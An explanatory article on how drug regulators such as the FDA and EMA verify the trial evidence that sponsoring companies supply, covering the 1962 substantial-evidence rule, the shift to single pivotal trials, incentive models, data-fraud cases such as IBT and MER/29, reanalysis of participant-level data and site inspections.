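# How drug regulators check the trial data that companies supply, and which of those checks suit AI

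## Who produces the evidence for a new drug and who checks it

In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a government agency, the regulator, has agreed that it works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); in the European Union the European Medicines Agency does the scientific assessment. Regulators rarely test drugs on patients themselves. Instead, they judge trials run by a sponsor, the company or institution that applies for approval. For a new drug, the sponsor is nearly always the company that hopes to sell it. That company designs the trials, pays for them, usually analyses the results, and earns money from sales if the drug is approved.

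### From the laboratory to the decision

A company with a new tablet for preventing migraine would first test it on cells and animals, looking for toxic effects and for a dose that people might tolerate. Animal tests don't always predict how people will react. In 2006 six healthy volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412, which monkeys had tolerated at up to 500 times the planned human dose. Within minutes all six had a life-threatening immune reaction, according to the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026). The agency now encourages companies to use human cells and computer models where it can. A 2022 law also replaced "animal tests" in the statute with the broader "nonclinical tests", as the law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *FDA's Roadmap to Reducing Preclinical Animal Safety Studies*.

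Before anyone takes the tablet, the company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and the written plan, or protocol, for each proposed study. The agency then has 30 days to review them. It rarely blocks a trial at this point, according to *Step 3*, an FDA public guide to clinical research. The agency will advise on trial design at any stage, but companies don't have to follow its advice.

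Human testing has three phases. Phase 1 lasts several months and involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find out how much of the drug people can tolerate. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and looks for side effects and first signs of benefit. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. According to the FDA's approximate figures, 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% of those get through phase 2, and 25–30% of the remainder get through phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases.

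Phase 3 usually includes the pivotal trials, which are meant to provide the main proof that the drug works. Suppose the company enrols 1,000 people with frequent migraine. A computer randomly assigns each person to either the drug or a placebo, an identical-looking tablet with no active ingredient. This is called randomisation, and it means the two groups differ only by luck in age, severity and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If a later difference between the groups is too big to be explained by luck, the drug is the likely cause. Patients and doctors do not know who is taking which tablet (blinding), so their hopes cannot influence what they report.

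The protocol also names an endpoint, which is what the trial measures to judge the drug. Here it might be the number of days with migraine in the third month. Staff record every adverse event, meaning any harm to a participant during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. They include even a broken ankle, because the tablet could have caused a dizzy spell that led to the fall. Nobody can tell whether it did from a single patient, but comparing the number of falls in the two groups gives a better answer. However, a harm that affects one user in 10,000 will most likely not appear among the 500 people who took the real tablet.

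A trial produces records at very different levels of detail. The participant-level data are the records of each person, such as a headache diary, blood test results or a report of a fall. The company's statisticians use these data to calculate averages and comparisons, and the company writes a clinical study report, its full account of the trial for regulators, which is often thousands of pages long. A journal article of perhaps ten pages may follow, and this is what most doctors who read about the trial will see.

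The company then applies for approval. The application must include reports on all the company's studies, data and analyses, and the proposed prescribing information. The next part of the FDA's guide, *Step 4*, describes a team in which a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data and a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld results. The team has 6 to 10 months and may ask a committee of outside experts for advice. It makes a recommendation to a senior official, who decides. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. For decades this usually meant two pivotal trials, but since February 2026 the default has been one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. If the FDA cannot approve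 the application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why.

### What a significant result means

Say the tablet group averages six migraine days in the third month and the placebo group seven. Chance could produce that gap, because two groups of 500 people would probably differ a little even if both took the placebo. So statisticians calculate how often a gap at least this large would occur if the tablet did nothing. If it would occur less than 5% of the time, they call the result statistically significant.

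A false positive is a significant result in favour of a drug that does nothing. Chance can make either group look better, so under the 5% rule such a drug will look significantly better than placebo in about one trial in forty. Two separate trials of the drug would both give a false positive in only one pair in 1,600.

Those odds hold only if the company chose a single test in advance. If it measures twenty unrelated outcomes and can pick whichever looks best, the chance that a useless tablet passes on at least one is 1 − (39/40)²⁰, or about 40%. A reader who hears about only that outcome can't tell that it was picked from twenty. Significance also doesn't measure the size of the benefit, so in a big enough trial, a tablet that prevents one migraine a year can pass.

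### Why the interested party runs the trials

The main reason companies run the trials is money. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites an estimate that the median industry-funded phase 3 trial costs $21.4 million (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025). Developing a new treatment costs $1–2 billion, including failures, according to *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?*. A company can hope to recover that from sales. A government that took over the trials would have to pay for all of them, though most fail, and would have to decide which companies' drugs to test, as investors do now. The company also has expertise, since it makes the drug, knows its chemistry and holds the animal data.

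Companies rarely pay for a trial and leave the work to others. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 169 randomised trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Industry had paid for 12 that outsiders seemed to have run independently. Another 69 were industry-sponsored in the full sense, and academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part in just one of those.

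The case for publicly run trials is that the people running them have no stake in the result and can test things no company has a reason to test. The best-known recent example is RECOVERY, which researchers at the University of Oxford ran with British public money during the covid-19 pandemic. It opened in March 2020, and by 16 June its first results showed that a cheap old steroid cut deaths by up to a third among hospital patients with severe breathing trouble. *Expanding the Use of Real-World Evidence Can Make FDA Regulatory Decisions Faster* (Lutter, 2025), a think-tank brief in favour of cheaper trials, says RECOVERY had about 49,000 patients and cost about $500 for each, roughly 1.6% of the usual figure in a phase 3 trial of an anti-infective drug. The total comes to about $25 million, not far above the median for a single industry trial. The FDA later used RECOVERY's results on another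 drug, tocilizumab, in authorising it for covid-19.

It is less clear how far this applies to new drugs. RECOVERY drew on routine health records, which suit an endpoint such as death but not one that patients must record themselves, such as headaches in a diary. Its first success was with a drug whose side effects doctors already knew well. FDA officials whom Lutter cites thought such trials were probably wrong for a drug whose safety is still poorly understood, as is true of most drugs when a company needs a pivotal trial.

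For now, the dependence on companies for evidence is growing. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. The number of studies behind each approval fell, the share with industry sponsors rose, and the US National Institutes of Health supported fewer studies.

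### Where the sponsor has a choice

The FDA allows sponsors "wide latitude" in how they design a trial. The migraine company could bias the result at any of five points, starting with the design.

| Point of choice | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Design | The company compares its tablet with a rival drug at half the rival's usual dose. |
| Conduct | It watches the results come in and stops the trial in a month when the tablet happens to be ahead. |
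| Analysis | It leaves out everyone who gave up the tablet because of side effects. |
| What to report | It runs two trials and publishes the one that succeeded. |
| Description of harms | It records six faints as "dizziness". |

None of these requires anyone to fake a number, and some, such as stopping a trial early, can be done for good reasons. They also differ in how easily an outsider can catch them. Anyone who reads the protocol can see the half dose, but only someone with the participant-level data can see the six faints. For some industry trials, as Hróbjartsson and colleagues note, only the sponsor has access to the complete dataset.

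### Do sponsors' trials favour sponsors?

The standard source here is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, an international network that collects and weighs medical research. The review found 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review expresses the comparison as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that if 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data.

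| Industry studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

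The reviewers call the results on harms "similar", which seems generous, because the interval from the four papers is too wide to show whether they differ. The figure for whether products work is more certain, though the reviewers graded even that evidence as only moderate in quality.

The last row of the table is surprising. The industry studies did better on blinding, and the reviewers found no difference in randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes. They concluded that the usual checklists for trial quality miss an industry bias. That may be right, but the ratios alone do not prove it, because the two sets of studies were not testing the same things. For example, a company that drops its weak drugs early will have more successes later, even if its trials are unbiased.

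An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin and colleagues, 2003), also suggested less innocent explanations: poorly chosen comparison drugs and unpublished failures. Trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, fit the first explanation. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that, in industry-funded trials comparing a statin with another drug, the odds of a significant result favouring the drug under test were about 20 times higher when its maker had paid for the trial. The interval is very wide (4 to 93), but an effect of that size is hard to explain by companies picking good drugs, since the rival drugs were mostly good too.

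A cleaner approach is to compare commercially funded trials with similar trials that were not. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies that had made this comparison within meta-analyses, whose trials earlier researchers had thought similar enough to combine. Across 2,725 trials, the difference was small and could have been chance. The ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, where a ratio below 1 means that commercial trials exaggerate the treatment's effect. But where the funder was at high risk of having influenced the trial, the exaggeration averaged 12%. A larger project, COMFIT, has assembled 4,936 trials to make the same comparison. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) reports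 a preliminary exaggeration of 10%, based on about a fifth of those trials.

The bias therefore looks real but modest when similar trials are compared, and it seems to depend more on the company's involvement in the work than on its funding. Such a comparison would miss much of what a sponsor gains by choosing an easy question, because it covers only trials that asked much the same one. It also cannot include trials whose results nobody released. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024), however, argue in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down* that funding alone should not count against a study. They point to a survey of three leading journals in which industry trials were more often blinded and more often had their results posted on a public register. In the same survey, industry trials more often used a placebo instead of a rival drug, and more often measured a substitute such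 as a blood test result instead of how patients fared. Those choices affect what a trial asks, so they can make its question easier even when the trial is run impeccably.

### Three kinds of failure

When the evidence on a drug misleads people, it matters a good deal who had the data, because the remedies are different.

Sometimes the company keeps data from the regulator. Suppose the migraine firm ran a small trial abroad in which several patients fainted, and left it out of the application. However careful the FDA's reviewers were, they could still approve the tablet, since they cannot examine a trial they have never heard of. It helps if the regulator can inspect the company or force it to hand over documents, and if hiding them carries a penalty.

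In other cases the regulator has the data and doctors do not. The company submits one successful trial and one failed trial, and the FDA weighs both and approves the tablet as slightly useful. Only the successful trial appears in a journal, so doctors prescribe the tablet as though it worked well. Publishing the failed trial would help, but more inspections would not, because the company has already told the regulator everything.

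Sometimes everyone has the data but misreads them. For example, the published tables may include the faints, but these cluster among older patients who also take blood pressure pills, and no one has compared that group with similar patients on placebo. Someone has to analyse the data differently or run a trial that can answer the question, because releasing the same tables again would not help.

A company can technically hand over its data while leaving some harms hard to see. If it files six faints under "dizziness", a reviewer who reads only the summary tables will not know that anyone fainted.

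## From 1937: the law comes to demand controlled trials

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing the government any evidence. A 1906 law banned false labels about a drug's ingredients, and a 1912 law banned false labels about its benefits, but officials could act only once the drug was on sale.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze that damages the kidneys and nerves. The company did not test the mixture on animals. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. The bottles contained what Massengill said they contained. The only law the company had broken, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, was the one that reserved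 the word "elixir" for medicines containing alcohol.

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but not that it worked. If the FDA did not object within a fixed time, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

### Two drugs from one company

The FDA judged a drug's safety from the data its maker supplied, and in 1960 the William S. Merrell Company supplied false data on triparanol, a cholesterol-lowering drug it wanted to sell as MER/29. A former laboratory technician later told the FDA that her superiors had ordered her to falsify the records of a sick monkey. Inspectors visited the company in April 1962 and found that its records did not match its application. Merrell stopped selling the drug that month and wrote to 230,000 doctors that it was acting "out of an abundance of caution". Almost half a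 million patients were taking MER/29, according to *Time*. Some users had developed cataracts or lost their hair. In 1964 the company pleaded no contest to criminal charges over the false data and paid $80,000 in fines.

While MER/29 was on sale, Merrell also applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* recounts that companies marketed the drug in 46 countries and that many women took it for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. She didn't trust the company's safety data, according to Global Health NOW, and asked for more. Each time she found the application incomplete, the 60 days started again. She had read a British report of nerve damage in long-term users, and she asked whether the drug might also harm a fetus. In November 1961, before Merrell had satisfied her, a German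 doctor linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Merrell withdrew its application.

Kelsey held up the drug without knowing about the birth defects. She did so because the law put the burden of proof on the company, and the company had not met it. But the law also let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no oversight. Nearly 20,000 American patients received thalidomide this way, including more than 3,700 women of childbearing age, according to HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026).

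### Substantial evidence

Senator Estes Kefauver had been attacking the drug industry over its prices, at a time when spending on medicines was rising quickly (Wilkening, 2019, *The price of pills*). His bill to lower prices did not have the votes to pass. After thalidomide, Congress removed most of the price provisions, concentrated on safety and effectiveness, and passed the bill in October 1962, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

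Congress responded to the danger of thalidomide by demanding proof that drugs work, even though the existing safety rule had kept the drug off the US market. It did so because nobody can judge a drug's safety without knowing its benefit. A patient may accept hair loss from a drug that cures cancer, but no harm is worth accepting from a drug that does nothing.

Under the 1962 amendments the FDA had to approve a drug before a company could sell it, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had missed a deadline. The company also had to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, and testimonials from doctors were no longer enough. The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. The investigations must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug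 has the effect its label claims.

The FDA's regulations set out what makes a trial "adequate and well-controlled", and its draft guide for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), explains them. A trial must separate the drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". Any of these could make a useless migraine tablet look effective. People tend to join a migraine trial during a bad spell, so many would improve without treatment. Others feel better because they have taken a tablet, and a hopeful doctor may decide that a doubtful headache doesn't count.

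A trial needs a control group, a fair way of assigning patients to groups, such as randomisation, and precautions against bias, such as blinding. It also needs a clearly defined and reliable endpoint and a suitable analysis. The control group can take a placebo, a different dose of the drug, an established drug or nothing. Sometimes the company may use the records of past patients instead, but this comparison is weak unless the disease follows a predictable course and the drug's effect is too large for bias to explain.

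A comparison with an established drug can mislead too. If the company only sets out to show that its drug is no worse, similar results could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. Bad execution can also ruin a well-designed trial. The FDA gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, in which the drug's effects reveal who is taking it. Patients who know they have the real drug may try harder.

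The new standard also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938 after reviewing only their safety. About 4,000 of them were still being sold. From 1966 to 1969 the National Academy of Sciences had 30 panels of six experts rate the companies' evidence, according to an FDA history. The agency spent many years acting on the ratings, and by 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still undecided. "Not effective" meant that the evidence was inadequate, so some of these drugs may have worked. Still, doctors had prescribed them for years, which suggests that useless drugs don't quickly lose their customers.

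### Why two trials

The 1962 law refers to "investigations" in the plural, and the FDA usually took this to mean at least two. The main reason for a second trial is that a useless drug can pass one by chance. At the usual error rate of 2.5%, requiring two trials cuts that drug's chance of passing from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,600.

How much this matters depends on how many useless drugs companies test. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach pivotal trials, only 100 of them work, and each trial detects a working drug 80% of the time. If the FDA asks for one trial, 80 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so more than a fifth of the approvals are mistakes. If it asks for two, 64 working drugs pass, along with an average of about half a useless one. The second trial prevents nearly all the mistakes, but it also keeps another 16 working drugs from patients unless companies make their trials larger.

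The 1 in 1,600 figure accounts only for chance. Two trials with the same flaw can give the same wrong result, so the FDA notes that two different trials may be more convincing than one trial repeated exactly.

### When a useless drug is worth testing

That example fixed the number of useless drugs, but companies choose which drugs to test, and an easier test makes worse drugs worth testing. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, treats approval as a game between a regulator and a company that knows whether its product works. If the regulator passes useless drugs with probability *a*, a trial costs *c* and approval is worth *b*, the company can expect to gain *ab* − *c* from testing a useless drug, so it will not test one if *a* is below *c*/*b*.

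Suppose approval is worth $10 billion and a trial costs $100 million. Then *c*/*b* is 1%, and a single trial with an error rate of 2.5% is too easy to pass.

| For a useless drug | One trial | Two trials in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Expected income | $250 million | $6.25 million |
| Expected cost | $100 million | $102.5 million |
| Expected result | $150 million gain | $96.25 million loss |

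The second trial adds only $2.5 million to the expected cost of testing a useless drug, because the company runs it only if the first succeeds. The company can expect to profit from testing such a drug if approval is worth more than $4 billion when one trial is required, or more than $164 billion when two are.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) did similar sums for the FDA in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, assuming that pivotal trials cost $50 million in total. Under a two-trial rule, a company that tested a placebo would expect to lose $44 million if approval were worth $10 billion, and to gain $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. Under a one-trial rule with a stricter error rate of 0.5%, the company would expect to break even at $10 billion and gain $450 million at $100 billion.

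Few drugs earn that much. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) calculated that for an average phase 3 trial, an error rate of about 15% would be low enough to deter companies with useless drugs. The worry therefore applies to the most profitable drugs and to cheap trials.

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that companies seldom know a drug is useless. More often they have a drug that is unlikely to work, and the two-trial rule often does not deter them from testing it. In the $10 billion case, again with trials that detect 80% of working drugs, two trials are worth running for any drug with more than about a 1.5% chance of working. The second trial is still very useful, because it rejects most of the useless drugs that pass the first. If companies tested many drugs with a 1.5% chance of working, about 6% of those approved after two trials would be useless, compared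 with two-thirds of those approved after one.

Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, study companies that are unsure about their drugs and dislike risk. A company that pays for a trial must have some confidence in its drug, so the researchers can calculate an upper limit on the share of approvals that are mistakes. With a $200 million trial and a working drug worth $25 billion, the limit is 7.2% under the two-trial rule and 38.8% under the stricter one-trial rule. If companies are very averse to risk, the limits fall to 3.5% and 22.9%. The limits are much lower for less lucrative drugs, and the researchers suggest that the FDA might consider relaxing its standard for those drugs.

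The invented case also assumes that a useless drug would earn as much as a good one, but insurers might refuse to pay for it, and patients might sue. Shi and colleagues cap the profit on a useless drug at $800 million. A $100 million trial would then bring in $20 million on average, so nobody would test a drug they knew to be useless. That cap may be too low for a disease whose symptoms come and go, because neither patients nor doctors can easily tell that a drug isn't working.

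A company must also pay to get a drug as far as a pivotal trial. Prasad, McCabe and Mailankody (2018), in *Low-value approvals and high prices might incentivize ineffective drug development*, argued that testing inert chemicals as cancer drugs could, hypothetically, already be profitable. They compared the $440 million cost of 20 trials with median sales of $1.67 billion per drug. The trade newsletter The Cancer Letter sent their article to three anonymous reviewers and published the exchange in *Reviews of Prasad's "thought experiment"*. One reviewer pointed out that half of all false positives favour the control group, so a company would need 40 trials. After adding the earlier phases and counting profit instead of sales, the reviewer estimated costs of $1.56 billion and a profit of $500 million.

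Prasad and McCabe replied that companies often test a drug they already own against other cancers, so they have already paid for the early work. They added that sales continue for about ten years beyond the four they had counted. The reviewer was right about the 40 trials if the FDA applies its usual error rate, but the point about drugs that companies already own is good. That point makes the calculation more worrying for new uses of old drugs than for new drugs.

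All these sums also assume that a company cannot run extra trials and report only the best.

Bates and colleagues would rather tie the profit a company may make to the strength of its evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to do this when results arrive in stages. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, designed so that a useless drug has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, even if the company can stop whenever it likes. A company that had paid $100 million to enter could earn up to $4 billion on reaching that score, and testing a useless drug would not be profitable on average. The FDA does not limit profits, so this remains theoretical.

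### One trial becomes the default

In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as a trial in a related disease or data on how the drug works in the body. Two trials remained the norm for many common diseases, but not for cancer or rare diseases. By 2024, 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre relied on a single trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. At least for a time, the FDA seems to have wanted very strong results when it relied on one trial. Bates and colleagues cite a study of drugs approved on one pivotal trial from 2012 to 2016, excluding drugs for cancer and rare diseases. In each of those trials, chance alone would have produced so large a difference less than 0.5% of the time.

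In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, made one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default for all new drugs. Prasad had warned in 2018 about approvals based on single trials. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept that a second trial prevents nearly all false positives. But they argue that this matters most when companies have little reason to expect the substances they test to work. Today, they say, researchers usually know what a drug does in the body and can check whether blood tests and other measurements change as expected. They cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and whose effect later showed up in national death rates.

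They also argue that one good trial is better than two badly designed ones, and that reviewers will have more time to examine a single trial. They estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30–150 million, so dropping one would save money and could weaken the industry's case for high prices. The FDA could still ask for a second trial if, for example, a drug's mechanism is unclear or its endpoint is short-term.

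The point about design is right, but a company can run two good trials. The argument from biology is weaker than it looks. Most drugs that reach phase 3 already have a plausible mechanism and encouraging early results, yet by the FDA's own figures, 70–75% of drugs that enter phase 3 do not get past it, though some fail for reasons other than not working, such as side effects. In the $10 billion case, one trial plus confirmatory evidence would deter a company with a useless drug only if the confirmatory evidence screened out at least six in ten of the useless drugs that passed the trial. A second trial screens out 39 in 40. A trial of the same drug in a closely related disease might come close to that, but a good theory of how the drug works probably would not.

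Much of the early criticism was about how the two men had made the change. Al-Faruque reported that Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who they had consulted and what data they had used. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the FDA's main drug centre, said the policy was one of his reasons for leaving the agency. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the article's scientific considerations were reasonable but said a short journal piece could not cover the details a policy needs.

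Others doubted that much would change. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the FDA would probably still want two trials for common diseases, but he thought the balance of power had shifted because the FDA would now have to explain why it wanted a second one. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, warned that for conditions such as diabetes, even one large trial might not reveal all of a drug's benefits and risks. That objection would hold even if the FDA could be certain that the drug worked, because a second trial also adds patients who might reveal harms.

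The law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out in *One and Done* that the FDA could reverse a policy announced in a journal at any time, without any formal process. In June 2026 the agency put the policy into a revised draft of its guidance on substantial evidence. Prasad and Makary had both left their posts by then, judging by Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

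The draft is more cautious than the article. A company with one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong confirmatory evidence, normally from other controlled trials of related drugs or in related diseases. In a highly persuasive trial, the FDA expects an endpoint that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible harm, consistent results across important groups of patients, and very little missing data. It also warns that the usual 2.5% error rate may be too high when there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. For serious diseases without good treatments, it may accept a higher one.

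If the FDA applied the stricter rate to drugs with weak early evidence, it would regain some of the protection that the second trial gave. But the draft gives no figure, and even a final version would not bind the agency. The public could comment until 22 September 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDA revises draft guidance on substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026).

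## From the 1970s: regulators recompute results and inspect trial sites

After 1962 companies had to run controlled trials, but the results of even a controlled trial are unreliable if someone invents the data. Merrell had invented some of its data for MER/29, and a former employee helped the FDA discover this. The agency began to inspect laboratories and trial sites systematically only in the late 1970s, after a much larger fraud.

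### Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. According to *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023), it ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35–40% of all the tests by private American laboratories. The two historians worked from internal documents of the chemical company Monsanto, IBT's largest customer. Both have appeared as expert witnesses against Monsanto.

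Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, later described the rat rooms under oath. Wild rats got in and chewed the feet of the caged ones. Dead animals rotted until nobody could examine their tissues, and staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. Smith watched his superior, Paul Wright, make up weights for rats that nobody had weighed. Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto and later went back. In 1975 a Monsanto manager objected to a draft report that called one of the company's chemicals "slightly tumorigenic", and IBT changed the phrase to "does not appear to be carcinogenic".

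The finished reports looked rigorous and showed none of this. In 1976 the FDA noticed inconsistent data in one IBT study and began to examine others. By then it had relied on IBT's work to approve an antibacterial ingredient for soaps. It proposed withdrawing its approval of naproxen, a painkiller IBT had tested. A court convicted Wright and two other managers of fraud in 1983. Some pesticides had also reached the market on the basis of IBT's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting, according to the EPA, the US environmental agency.

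According to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, the FDA surveyed other laboratories and found that IBT was not the only one with such problems. The FDA's rules on good laboratory practice took effect in June 1979. A laboratory must write a plan for each study, make one scientist responsible for it, keep the original records, and have staff who are not working on the study check it. The FDA also set up a Bioresearch Monitoring Program, whose inspectors visit the doctors who run human trials, the sponsors, their contractors and the ethics boards that approve trials.

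### Rerunning the analysis

When the migraine company applies for approval, it sends the FDA a clinical study report and two sets of data files for each pivotal trial. One set contains what staff recorded, including every diary entry, blood test and adverse event. The other contains what the company's statisticians calculated from those records, such as each patient's migraine days in the third month. With both sets, a reviewer can trace a figure in a summary table back to individual diaries. Trials that began after 17 December 2016 must generally use standard formats, so the same software works on every company's files.

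An FDA statistician first repeats the company's main analysis, following the protocol. If the answer is different, there is an error in either the data or the company's method. The Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999) summarises a workshop where FDA officials described a company that had left the results of some analyses required by the protocol out of its application. FDA staff ran those analyses and got a significant result that counted against the product.

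The statistician then tries other reasonable analyses to see whether the result depends on a choice the company made. Dropouts are a common problem. Suppose 100 of the 500 people on the tablet dropped out because it made them dizzy, while only 20 of the 500 on placebo dropped out. Those who stayed averaged six migraine days on the tablet and seven on placebo, so the company reports a benefit of one day. But people who stop taking a tablet lose whatever benefit it gave them. If the statistician assumes that everyone who dropped out went back to nine migraine days, their level before the trial, the averages become 6.6 and 7.1, and the benefit falls to about half a day. This can happen even when nobody has falsified anything, and the statistician needs the participant-level data to calculate it.

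Meanwhile the medical officer reads individual patients' records. The company must supply the full trial record of everyone who died or who dropped out because of an adverse event, and the officer checks whether the company's description matches the record. A patient who "withdrew for personal reasons" the day after fainting should probably be counted among the harms. A death that the trial doctor attributed to heart disease may seem more likely to be due to the drug if there were three similar deaths at other sites. Reviewers also compare the sites and look for odd patterns, such as a clinic where the drug works far better than elsewhere. At the time of the workshop, reviewers often spent half or more of their time checking whether the data were valid.

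This work still finds problems that journal readers never hear about. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) describes how researchers in Beijing compared the published trials of three cancer drugs with the FDA's own analyses. For olaparib, the FDA found signs that men with prostate cancer who lacked a BRCA gene variant might do worse on the drug, and it approved the drug only for men with the variant. The journal article didn't mention these signs. In a trial of sotorasib, doctors knew which patients were getting the drug, and their readings of the scans favoured it. The company had also asked for some scans to be read again, which changed the interim results. For the third drug, a cell therapy, the FDA noticed extra deaths early in treatment. The researchers picked these examples from drugs that the FDA had doubted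 enough to refer to its outside advisers, so the examples don't show how often journal articles leave out such problems.

### Inspecting the sites

A dataset can be perfectly consistent and still describe patients who do not exist. To find that out, somebody has to visit the clinic.

The FDA mainly inspects the sites that matter most to the result, because they enrolled many patients or because the drug did especially well there. It also follows up complaints and earlier problems. An inspector compares the company's data with the clinic's source records: medical charts, laboratory printouts, consent forms and the log of tablets received and handed out. The inspector might check whether a patient had migraine before the trial, or whether a chart mentions a faint that is missing from the dataset. In the late 1990s, one such inspection in the United States took about 70 hours, including preparation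 and the written report, and cost $7,350.

In 1997 the FDA made 302 of these inspections in the United States. Inspectors found nothing wrong in about 40% of them, faults that the doctor could correct in 56%, and major violations in 3%. The most common faults were departures from the protocol, followed by problems with patients' consent and poor records. Abroad, inspectors found problems serious enough for further regulatory action in 17% of inspections. Because the FDA doesn't choose sites at random, these percentages are a poor guide to trial sites in general.

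Deliberate misconduct turned up in no more than 1–3% of inspections a year, but one dishonest doctor can affect many drugs. When the FDA reviewed six serious cases, it found that one of the doctors had worked on 91 applications for 47 sponsors. The sponsors should have noticed most of the violations through their own monitoring. They had left these doctors' data out of their analyses, but none had told the FDA, and the regulations did not require them to.

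Participants at the workshop also heard about a case in which the FDA learned, after approving a new use for a cancer drug, that one of the trial's 157 main sites had falsified data. The result held without that site, but other sites might have cheated too. FDA statisticians calculated that the drug's benefit would stay statistically significant unless they excluded all of the 15 most influential sites. Inspectors then audited 41 sites, including the four most influential, and checked 13 key facts about every patient there. The drug's benefit remained after every site with a discrepancy was excluded. The audit took place ten years after the events, and the FDA considered it too expensive to repeat for every application.

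The officials concluded that randomisation and blinding are the best defence against fraud. A doctor who invents patients without knowing who is on the drug will invent similar results for both groups, which makes a working drug look weaker. That protection disappears when the company wants to show that two drugs are equally good or equally safe, because the invented results make the drugs look more alike.

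### Europe catches up

The European Medicines Agency has long relied more on the sponsor's own analyses. Companies send it summaries, or lists of individual patients as PDF files, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. Assessors can't easily calculate anything from these lists. The agency can ask for usable data but doesn't get them by default (Rueckbeil, 2024, *Clinical trials raw data pilot*). So when European assessors doubt how a company accounted for patients who dropped out, they often have to ask the company to redo its analysis.

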